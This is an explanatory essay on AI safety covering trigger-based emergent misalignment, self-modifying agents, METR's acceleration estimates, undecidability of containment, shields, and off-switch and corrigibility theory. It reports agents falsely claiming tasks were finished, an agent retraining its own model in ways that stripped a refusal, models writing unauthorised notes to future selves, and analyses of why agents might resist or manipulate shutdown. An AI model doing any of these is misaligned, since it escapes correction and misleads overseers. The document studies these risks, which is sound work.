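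In another version of the experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when someone complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. Testers would have no reason to ask about fish unless they knew about the recipes, so a company that bought the model from someone else could miss the problem.

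These results concern developers as well as customers. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that emergent misalignment also arises when models learn to cheat for reward, including in a developer's production training.

### Agents that change themselves

In all of these cases, people set up the training or the memory. The closest thing to a machine that changes by itself is an agent that decides to alter its own instructions, code or weights.

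Some agents already have permission to edit their instructions. The Decoder describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to trick six agents that ran around the clock and could rewrite their own configuration files. *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers' account, reports unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another, and several cases in which an agent said it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed it had not. An owner who wants to know what an agent has changed should therefore check the files rather than ask the agent. According to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI has disclosed that some models in training wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries that let a long task continue after a memory reset.

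An agent can also change its weights if it can reach them. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a study in which one downloaded model powered both an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language and the coding agent that maintained that application. The application got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to fix this, without mentioning training.

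The agent traced the fault to the model it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model and deployed the new version, which changed both the application and future copies of the agent. In further tests, training started by an agent removed a refusal the model had learned and made it memorise sensitive information that it could later repeat. Each step was normal engineering, and nobody had ruled out the method the agent found for getting the result it had been asked for.

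The agent could retrain a model because someone had left it with access to the weights, the training tools and the power to deploy. Irregular found that agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had such access, and less often when the application itself offered a clear fix. A customer's agent that reaches a commercial model only over the internet has no weights to retrain. An organisation that runs its own models can get much the same protection by letting only people deploy them.

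Fan and colleagues found that a model could improve its own maths performance without training tools. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights a copy of those weights, its graded answers to maths problems and a way to run small tests, but blocked the usual training methods. The model worked out why it was failing and wrote new values directly into the weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. It was also fairly cautious, withdrawing its edit in five of its first eight sessions under these rules. Of the smaller models in the same family, the one with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero.

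This is the sort of machine Harari describes, although it exists in a laboratory and researchers gave it the means to improve itself. It also shows why a test on a small model can mislead, since anyone who tried this only on the smaller versions would have concluded that the models couldn't improve themselves this way.

### Does a tested safeguard carry over to the next model?

The largest changes come when developers deliberately replace one model with another, though AI now does a growing part of that work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI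 development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation and thought AI's help with the research was the likely cause.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate covers tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

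Even the lower figure matters for safety testing. If an assessment stays valid until models have improved by as much as they used to in a year, it lasts eight or nine months at 1.4 times the old pace and a little over six months at 1.9 times.

Developers do apply risk assessments of current models to future ones. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage from two of its models to be very low, and argued that the conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope. That is reasonable for a successor that closely resembles the tested model, but it is hard to know when the resemblance has ended. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those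 models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If developers and evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a scope written a year in advance is a weak guarantee that an earlier assessment still applies.

Built-in safeguards carry over to new models least well. A refusal comes from one model's training, so the developer has to train it into the next model and test it again. The same training method may still be usable, but its results can differ between models. Insecure code consistently corrupted only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, and size alone didn't determine which two. More capable models don't always do worse. In Shao and colleagues' 40 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily misled by its memory and GPT-5 the least, though both were among the strongest models of their time. A developer can't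 predict how a model will do from its capability score and has to test it.

Limits outside the model carry over better to the next one. The shop's 30-day check would reject a late refund from any assistant. But a more capable model may find a hole in the software that its predecessor missed, so an isolated computer that contained last year's model also needs to be tested again.

Harari's first premise is therefore wrong about the weights of most models, but much closer to the truth about the products built on them. People still decide which changes are possible when they give an assistant a memory or leave training tools where an agent can use them. The premise holds to the extent that they often can't foresee what the system will learn as a result.

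## Has containment been proved impossible, and what can be proved safe?

If people often can't foresee what a system will learn, it would help to have a program that could determine in advance whether any given AI will do harm. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no such program can exist, and concluded that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. The paper drew wide press attention after a journal published it in January 2021. The proof that no such program can exist is sound, but the conclusion about containment depends on an unusually strict definition of "containment".

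### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A short program could try one combination of numbers after another and stop only if it found a counterexample. Pierre de Fermat wrote the theorem down around 1637 and mathematicians didn't prove it until the 1990s, so for some 350 years nobody could have said whether this program would ever stop.

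The halting problem is to find one program that can take any program and any input and correctly determine, in a finite time, whether that program stops or runs forever on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists.

If a program called Halt could always tell whether any program stops on a given input, a programmer could use it to write a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the code of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If Halt returns "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if Halt returns "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary runs on its own code, whatever Halt returns about it is wrong, so Halt can't always be right.

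Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, which means that no single program can give the right answer in every case. Turing's result doesn't prevent people from finding the answer in a particular case. For example, mathematicians have proved that the Fermat program never stops.

### Why harm is at least as hard to predict

Alfonseca and colleagues begin with a best case, in which someone has already defined harm precisely enough for a program to use the definition. They then show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

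1. Suppose a program called Harm can examine any program and its input, and always returns the right answer, in a finite time, about whether running it will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then carries out a harmful act.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful act. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there. So HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops.
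4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. A "yes" means that T stops, and a "no" means that T runs forever.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

For example, T could be the Fermat search and the harmful act could be deleting a retailer's customer records. The program never deletes the records, but only because Fermat's Last Theorem is true. A checker that classified the program correctly would have had to settle the theorem, and someone could build a similar program around any other search that may or may not end.

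To extend the argument from harm to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, as an ordinary computer can if it has enough memory. They also define a machine as containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Most of the conclusion depends on that last condition. Sealing a computer in a room with no connections may well prevent harm, but it doesn't count as containment in this sense because it blocks harmless actions too.

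The result therefore rules out one procedure that judges every possible program correctly. Such a procedure would have to guarantee containment by stopping every harmful program, without losing any usefulness by blocking a harmless one. The proof depends very little on intelligence, since it also applies to the software on a laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues largely accept this. They point out that people run billions of programs without any proof that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes that it won't. They doubt that this confidence should extend to a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory can't settle the matter. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, similarly argues that the proof doesn't rule out practical work on the safety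 of future systems.

Even very small programs can be hard to check. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops, and whether a given program is a busy beaver is undecidable in general. Alfonseca and colleagues reported in 2016 that the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and that about 40 others were unresolved because nobody could show that they never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that the old record was the maximum. So an undecidable problem can be solved in individual cases, although the work gets harder very quickly. In 2016 the record for six states was already more than 10^36,534 steps.

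### Rice's theorem and the claim that AI is uncontrollable

Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers harm along with every other yes-or-no property of what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No single program can decide such a property for all programs. Examples include whether a program ever deletes a record and whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to alignment and find that no program can decide for every AI whether its outputs will always meet a given standard.

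Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to containment, because a contained machine must keep secrets while it works as well as in its final output. Two programs can give the same outputs even though one of them briefly writes a secret into memory where an observer could read it. Containment therefore depends partly on how a program computes, which Rice's theorem doesn't cover. Fox concludes that the decidability of containment is still open, though he suspects it is undecidable. A perfect checker is probably still impossible, because the HaltHarm construction uses the halting problem directly and seems to work just as well when the harmful act is leaking a secret.

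Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the much broader claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI. His argument draws on several fields besides computability theory. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks we will have to face it eventually and may get only one chance. He also thinks the burden of proof lies with those who believe control is possible. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and he knows of no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable.

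Asking for such an argument is fair, but its absence isn't evidence of impossibility. Yampolskiy quotes a reply to this sort of pessimism from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy does allow that simple programs are controllable. Engineers can verify a noughts-and-crosses program line by line, and he calls such a program safe in every sense.

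His case then depends on a non-mathematical premise. He expects safer AI to be the best we can get, and he argues that when human extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". But cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 1% would be very valuable, even to someone who thinks 1% is still far too high. If he means that nobody should build a machine carrying a 1% risk of extinction, many people would agree, but that is an argument about which risks to take, not a proof that control fails.

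Some more recent work makes the same unsupported inference. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use the halting problem to argue that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general systems. But undecidability means that no single method can sort all systems into aligned and misaligned, which doesn't show that any particular system is misaligned.

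### What the proof leaves open, and what it costs

A checker can avoid Turing's trap by approving a program only when it can prove the program is safe, and rejecting everything else. If its proofs are sound, it will never approve a harmful program, but it will reject some harmless ones. Before the 1990s it would have had to reject the Fermat program. Linux has a checker like this for small programs that users want to run inside its core. It rejects any program that it can't show will finish and stay within permitted memory, so programmers sometimes have to rewrite safe code to satisfy it.

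The property being checked determines how many useful programs a cautious checker refuses. Suppose a retailer approves only agents whose password doesn't allow them to delete records. This doesn't affect an agent that writes sales reports, but it prevents another agent from removing duplicate customer records. A more flexible version requires the AI to supply a proof of safety with each action. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that the checker can then stay fast, but the AI can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker to accept.

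Engineers can also verify one program at a time, or build systems out of parts they have already verified. Melo and colleagues stress that the impossibility result is about arbitrary systems. A developer who starts with a few components with proven properties, and combines them in ways that preserve those properties, can build endlessly many systems that are provably aligned with a given standard. This guarantee does not cover systems built in other ways, including today's leading language models, which developers train first and test afterwards.

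Another way to avoid the impossibility result is to cap the running time. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the same work, that this matters for agents because they run a model in a loop, which may never end. One pass through a typical neural network always finishes, because it is a fixed amount of arithmetic. If an agent must stop after, say, a million steps, the HaltHarm argument no longer applies, because a checker can run the program in isolation for a million steps and see whether it reaches the harmful act.

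The cap excludes every job that takes longer, which matters when agents work for days. Even with the cap, checking is possible only in principle, because the checker has to cover every input, and an input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values. Thirty-eight characters of ordinary text take up 304 bits, which gives more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A judging program checks each output as it appears and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default, so nobody has to predict the model's behaviour in advance. The filter uses extra computing time and loses some good answers, but Melo and colleagues consider writing the judging program the main difficulty. A program that checks one output at a time could also miss harm that an agent spreads over several steps, none of which looks bad by itself.

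### Can a proof survive a machine that changes itself?

Gumbau Mezquita objects that limiting AI to finite machines that always stop doesn't remove the problem. People can in principle check one fixed finite system exhaustively, though this can be infeasible in practice for something as large as chess, which has about 10^44 positions. But a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out any general procedure for checking a property across all finite systems. A developer who deploys one system doesn't obviously need such a procedure. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a general AI may rewrite itself into a different system, so a certificate for the present one isn't enough.

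This is about as close as mathematics comes to Harari's argument that a machine which changes by itself can escape its original design. Let Φ be a rule that turns a program *x* into its next version, Φ(*x*). Gumbau Mezquita considers whether one procedure could work out, for every program *x*, whether the following is true:

*x* is safe if and only if Φ(*x*) is safe

This too is a yes-or-no property of what a program does, so Rice's theorem applies to it if Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions. Knowing that a system is safe today doesn't provide a general method for telling whether it will be safe after its next change.

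Gumbau Mezquita goes further than the proof in concluding that lasting certification is available only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. A program that rewrites itself every night to greet users with a new number never stops changing, but if it contains no command for deleting anything, it is easy to prove that it will never delete a record. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all self-modifying systems, but it allows proofs about systems designed to change only in certain ways. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting Φ to a small set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though this somewhat limits the system's ability to improve.

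His result about testing is simpler and probably matters more in practice. If a checker examines only a finite number of inputs and passes any system that behaves well on them, some system will pass every time while misbehaving on other inputs. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes was nearly an example, since it gave clean answers until someone mentioned fishing. As Gumbau Mezquita says, whether a given product has a similar hidden flaw is an empirical question that no general theorem can answer.

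### A shield for a learning system

A shield is a separate, verified component that blocks any action by a learning system that could lead to a state defined as unsafe. It avoids the halting problem because it doesn't have to predict what the learner will do. Its designers work out which actions are dangerous in which situations, and the shield blocks them regardless of how the learner chose them.

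*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each switch. A learning program controls the valve and tries to save energy, but it isn't given the relationship between the water level and the heater's consumption, so it has to experiment.

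The shield won't let the program open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because once closed the valve must stay closed for three seconds, and the tank could lose 3 litres in that time. Between these limits the shield doesn't restrict the program.

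For more complicated rules, a computer works out the limits by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. The surroundings determine how the water flows, and the controller opens or closes the valve. The computer finds every position from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the surroundings do, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such position. The tank game has 602 positions, and computing the shield took less than a second.

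The shielded programs learned the best way to run the tank, and learned it considerably faster than unshielded ones. In a driving simulation, a car with a shield never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. However, the shield has to stay on after training, because a program that never experiences the consequences of its unsafe choices may keep making them.

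Control engineers use a similar condition for things that move continuously, such as cars and aircraft. They define a safety margin *h*, which is zero or more in every safe state *x*, and require that in each of those states the controller has some action available for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

where α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, and can't shrink at all once it reaches zero. A system that starts in the safe set and always takes such an action therefore never leaves it.

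A car is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so its margin is its distance from the wall minus 40 metres. With α set to 1 per second, the condition requires no braking at 60 metres. If the car is still doing 20 metres per second at 50 metres, it must brake at half strength or more, and at 40 metres it must brake as hard as it can. A learning system can choose the speed and route as long as a small piece of software enforces this rule.

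The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the figures behind it. If ice halves the car's braking power, the car needs 80 metres to stop, and a controller that begins braking at 60 metres will hit the wall even though the mathematics is correct. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second, the tank can overflow from 93 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into their method. When the surroundings do something the model excludes, the method counts the game as won, and the shield no longer guarantees anything. They call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach.

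### Why this is hard on the open internet

Shields and safe sets both need a model of the surroundings, a definition of harm and the power to block actions. For a water tank, an engineer can write the model and the definition on one page. For an agent with a web browser and an email account, only the power to block is available, since a shield in the scaffolding could stop any command.

A model of the AI's surroundings would have to include the people who read its emails, the websites it visits and the other agents it meets, some of them run by criminals. There is no limit like "at most 2 litres a second" on what a stranger might do with a message. Harm is also hard to define, because a £5,000 transfer may go to a supplier or a fraudster, and the command can look identical.

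Parts of the job can still have a shield. A shield can enforce the shoe shop's 30-day refund limit, because the shop records purchase dates and checking the limit takes only arithmetic. It can also enforce a daily spending cap. These checks limit particular losses without having to predict what customers will do. Even together, they don't prove that the agent won't harm the business, because it could stay within its spending cap and still insult customers.

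### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose contributors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes extending this kind of proof to much more capable systems by combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification according to that model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't. The resulting guarantee can therefore amount to risk-limited containment.

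They want this because they think testing can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the state of AI to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

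One proposed use is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification would require the machine to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen or a toxin, and the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The verifier would check that each sequence's risk stays below a set limit. This is a hard scientific problem, but it has a clear boundary, because the machine does only one thing and every order passes through it.

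A general chatbot is much harder to prove safe. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that it must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but enforcing it would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. A simple stand-in for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system starts optimising for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

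Critics can reasonably object that the world is too complex to model well enough. Alfonseca and colleagues had already dismissed formal verification for superintelligence in 2016, arguing that it works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty has to take in the state of the whole world.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. This guarantee weakens the longer an agent works. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, the guarantee for a 1,000-step task is only about 37%. Raising it to 99.9% requires reducing the chance of error per step to about one in a million.

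They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate models of the world are possible. That doesn't quite follow, because such an AI might have a good model that no person could read or check. A safety proof also has to cover everything the system might do, not just the one plan an attacker needs to work.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model those assumptions are at least written down where others can challenge them. For human behaviour, they suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring safety for all of them, without predicting which will happen. The wider that range, the more the verifier will block. For example, if the range includes a recipient who would misuse any information, the verifier will stop the agent from sending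 an email.

### Proofs for the software around an AI

Writing proofs about software by hand takes enormous effort. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to take over much of this work. They propose, for example, that an AI rewrite existing software and prove that the new version does what the old one was meant to do, without its bugs.

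People could trust such a proof without trusting the AI. Finding a proof is hard, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to do it. A simple program can therefore reject a bad proof from a far more capable system, however persuasive that system is, which is a modest counterexample to the idea that the less intelligent can't control the more intelligent.

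A proof covers only the property specified. For instance, proving that a shop's payment program can't crash with a memory error doesn't show that it calculates refunds correctly. Software proofs also assume that the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips.

Even so, such proofs should strengthen outside limits, because memory errors are a common source of security holes in the software that enforces those limits. Proving that software has no memory errors becomes more valuable as agents get better at finding them.

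Proofs of this kind cover the software around an AI, not the AI's intentions. If a retailer gives an agent a password that can delete customer records, a fully verified database will still delete them whenever the agent sends the command.

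## Will a learning AI go on accepting correction?

A retailer may still be safe if someone can stop an agent in time, even if nobody can prove that the agent will never delete the wrong records. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

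Relying on the switch is a problem because, as Hinton described, being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal. In Stuart Russell's example, this matters even for a robot that has no survival instinct and is only sent to fetch coffee. If the robot ranks plans by how likely they are to deliver the coffee, a plan that keeps people away from the switch may rank slightly higher. A simple program never considers such plans, but a more capable agent might, and it could also consider misleading the person at the switch or copying itself to another computer.

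### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, looked for conditions that would give an agent a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be negative. The robot aims to do as well as possible for the human, but it knows only how likely each value of U is. It can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human permits the action only if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of the possible values of U with every negative one replaced by zero.

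Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| The robot's choice | If U is +10 | If U is −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Waiting is the robot's best option because the human stops it when the outcome would be bad and lets it act when the outcome would be good. If the switch instead stopped the robot at random half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. The robot has a reason to defer only because the human's decision gives it information about U.

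Suppose the robot studies the human for a month and learns that U is +10. If the human never errs, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so waiting gains nothing. If she wrongly stops the robot one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, so the robot does better by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when the robot is certain of U, waiting is the best choice only if the human never errs.

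This can happen before the robot is certain. Suppose the human decides wrongly one time in ten, whichever value U has. At the original odds, waiting is still worth 4.6, easily more than the alternatives. But once the evidence makes the robot about 95% sure that U is +10, acting becomes the better choice. So learning what the human wants makes the robot more useful but also removes its reason to defer.

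Sometimes people wouldn't want an AI to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. A designer could keep a robot deferential by making it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then be less useful to its owner, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

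### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based an objection known as fully updated deference on this weakness. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to study them, but once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

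*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the dispute, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. The AI would accept correction about the colour but not about the paperclips, because it has no doubt that it should make them.

One reply is that an AI which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. It would also be odd to ask a rational agent to let people change its mind for ever, even after it has good evidence that they are confused. That seems right when the AI has learned correctly, but people want a switch for the times when it hasn't. If the robot is sure that U, the value of its action to the human, is +10 when it is really −20, a working switch would spare the human a loss of 20, but the robot would calculate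 no benefit from keeping it. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not defer because it might not value learning or, even if it does, might not be certain to learn our actual preferences.

Another reply is that human wishes are too complicated for an AI ever to be certain of them. This helps less than it seems to, because in the example 95% confidence was enough for the AI to stop accepting correction.

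A better reply is that people may know facts the AI doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences could still choose a course she knows to be disastrous, because it lacks some key piece of information. It would then have a reason to wait for her even if it had no doubt about her values. But the robot may also know things she doesn't, and the more it does, the weaker this reply becomes. Suppose she would stop the robot because an alarm has gone off, and only the robot can tell that the alarm is false. Bypassing her then serves her better than waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that, when knowledge is divided like this, even an AI helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown in optimal play.

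### Why a shutdown button is hard to add

In the off-switch game, deference is a by-product of doubt. Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown without resisting it, is meant to hold even when the AI is confident that the correction is a mistake. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied the simplest case, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five requirements:

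1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it does its normal job.

An obvious design gives the agent one score for its work and another for shutting down when someone presses a shutdown button. Suppose the work is worth 100 points if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that someone will. The agent can change that chance to 10% or 90% by manipulating the operator, but it loses 10 points' worth of work by doing so.

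If shutting down earns the agent 0 points, leaving the operator alone earns 50 on average and discouraging the operator from pressing the shutdown button earns 81, so the agent discourages the operator. If shutting down earns 200, leaving the operator alone earns 150 and provoking the operator into pressing the button earns 189, so the agent might do something harmful on purpose to get people to press it. The agent leaves the operator alone only when shutting down earns about 100, the same as carrying on.

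Soares and colleagues didn't think that penalties for deception or for blocking the button would solve this, because the agent would then have a reason to search for methods the penalties don't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fitting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil.

*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes building an AI that wants to be shut down. If such an AI found a way to escape control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn its developers about what it could do. It would still have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, though the paper argues that this problem isn't so serious.

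Most other work has tried to keep the two scores equal. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. A very capable AI would only need to take control of the detonator or the person, so he proposed making it indifferent. Soares and colleagues examined a version that adds a correction to the shutdown score:

correction = expected work score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if someone does

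The correction changes with the agent's prospects, so a sudden windfall doesn't give the agent a new reason to stay on. A proof shows that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up any of its work score just to change the chance of a press.

But the agent also won't give up anything to keep the button working. If it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even a slight delay to ensure the machines stop when the button is pressed. It therefore fails the requirement about successors.

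The agent also gains from arranging its own shutdown whenever things go badly. Suppose a coin toss will bring 10 points on heads and nothing on tails, so watching is worth 5 on average. The agent could first build an arm that presses the button on tails. The correction makes a press worth whatever the agent expects when nobody presses. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so a press on tails also counts as 10. The agent calculates that the arm raises the value of the toss to 10, so it builds one. Soares and colleagues concluded that no known design met all five requirements.

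### Agents that don't favour a longer life

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents meeting a few seemingly harmless conditions will often interfere with the shutdown button, either to keep people from pressing it or to get it pressed, even if they must give up something they value to do so. It also proves that more patient agents will give up more, which makes the problem worse for agents built to work towards distant goals.

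These results assume that an agent can rank any two outcomes. Thornley (2025) proposes dropping this assumption in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. His agent has preferences between lives of the same length, measured in steps before shutdown, but none between lives of different lengths. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and has no preference if it picks at random. For example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

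Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it allows people to shut it down, it makes 1 paperclip now and has a 10% chance of carrying on to make 2 more, an average of 1.2. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90% chance of carrying on to make 2, an average of 1.8. An agent that maximises the average therefore resists. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing the shutdown yields more paperclips in both cases, 1 rather than 0 in a short life and 3 rather than 2 in a long one. The agent ignores the fact that resisting makes a long life more likely, so it allows the shutdown.

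Thornley proves that an agent of this kind, if it also meets some conditions he expects of any competent agent, never resists when resisting would leave it worse off at one length of life and no better off at any other. He thinks this is true in almost every case, because resistance uses up time and computing power. One exception is an accident, such as the agent building its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. Another arises if the agent treats surviving its own resistance as evidence that it is powerful and will make many more paperclips later. The theorem doesn't rule out resistance in that case, though Thornley expects the agent to put so little effort into resisting that it would rarely succeed.

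Since this agent's willingness to stop doesn't come from doubt, learning more about people doesn't remove it. But further training might remove it, and the theorem covers only an agent that still has the property. The agent might also seem to have a reason to remove the property on its own by filling the gaps in its preferences, because someone can exploit those gaps through a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had free. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, provided that developers can train it to do so.

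He is also fairly optimistic about successors. An exact copy has the same property, and he argues that building a capable successor without it would take a training process that people could watch for. But Irregular's coding agent retrained its own model as a routine repair, and a successor could lose the property during a repair like that without any agent intending it.

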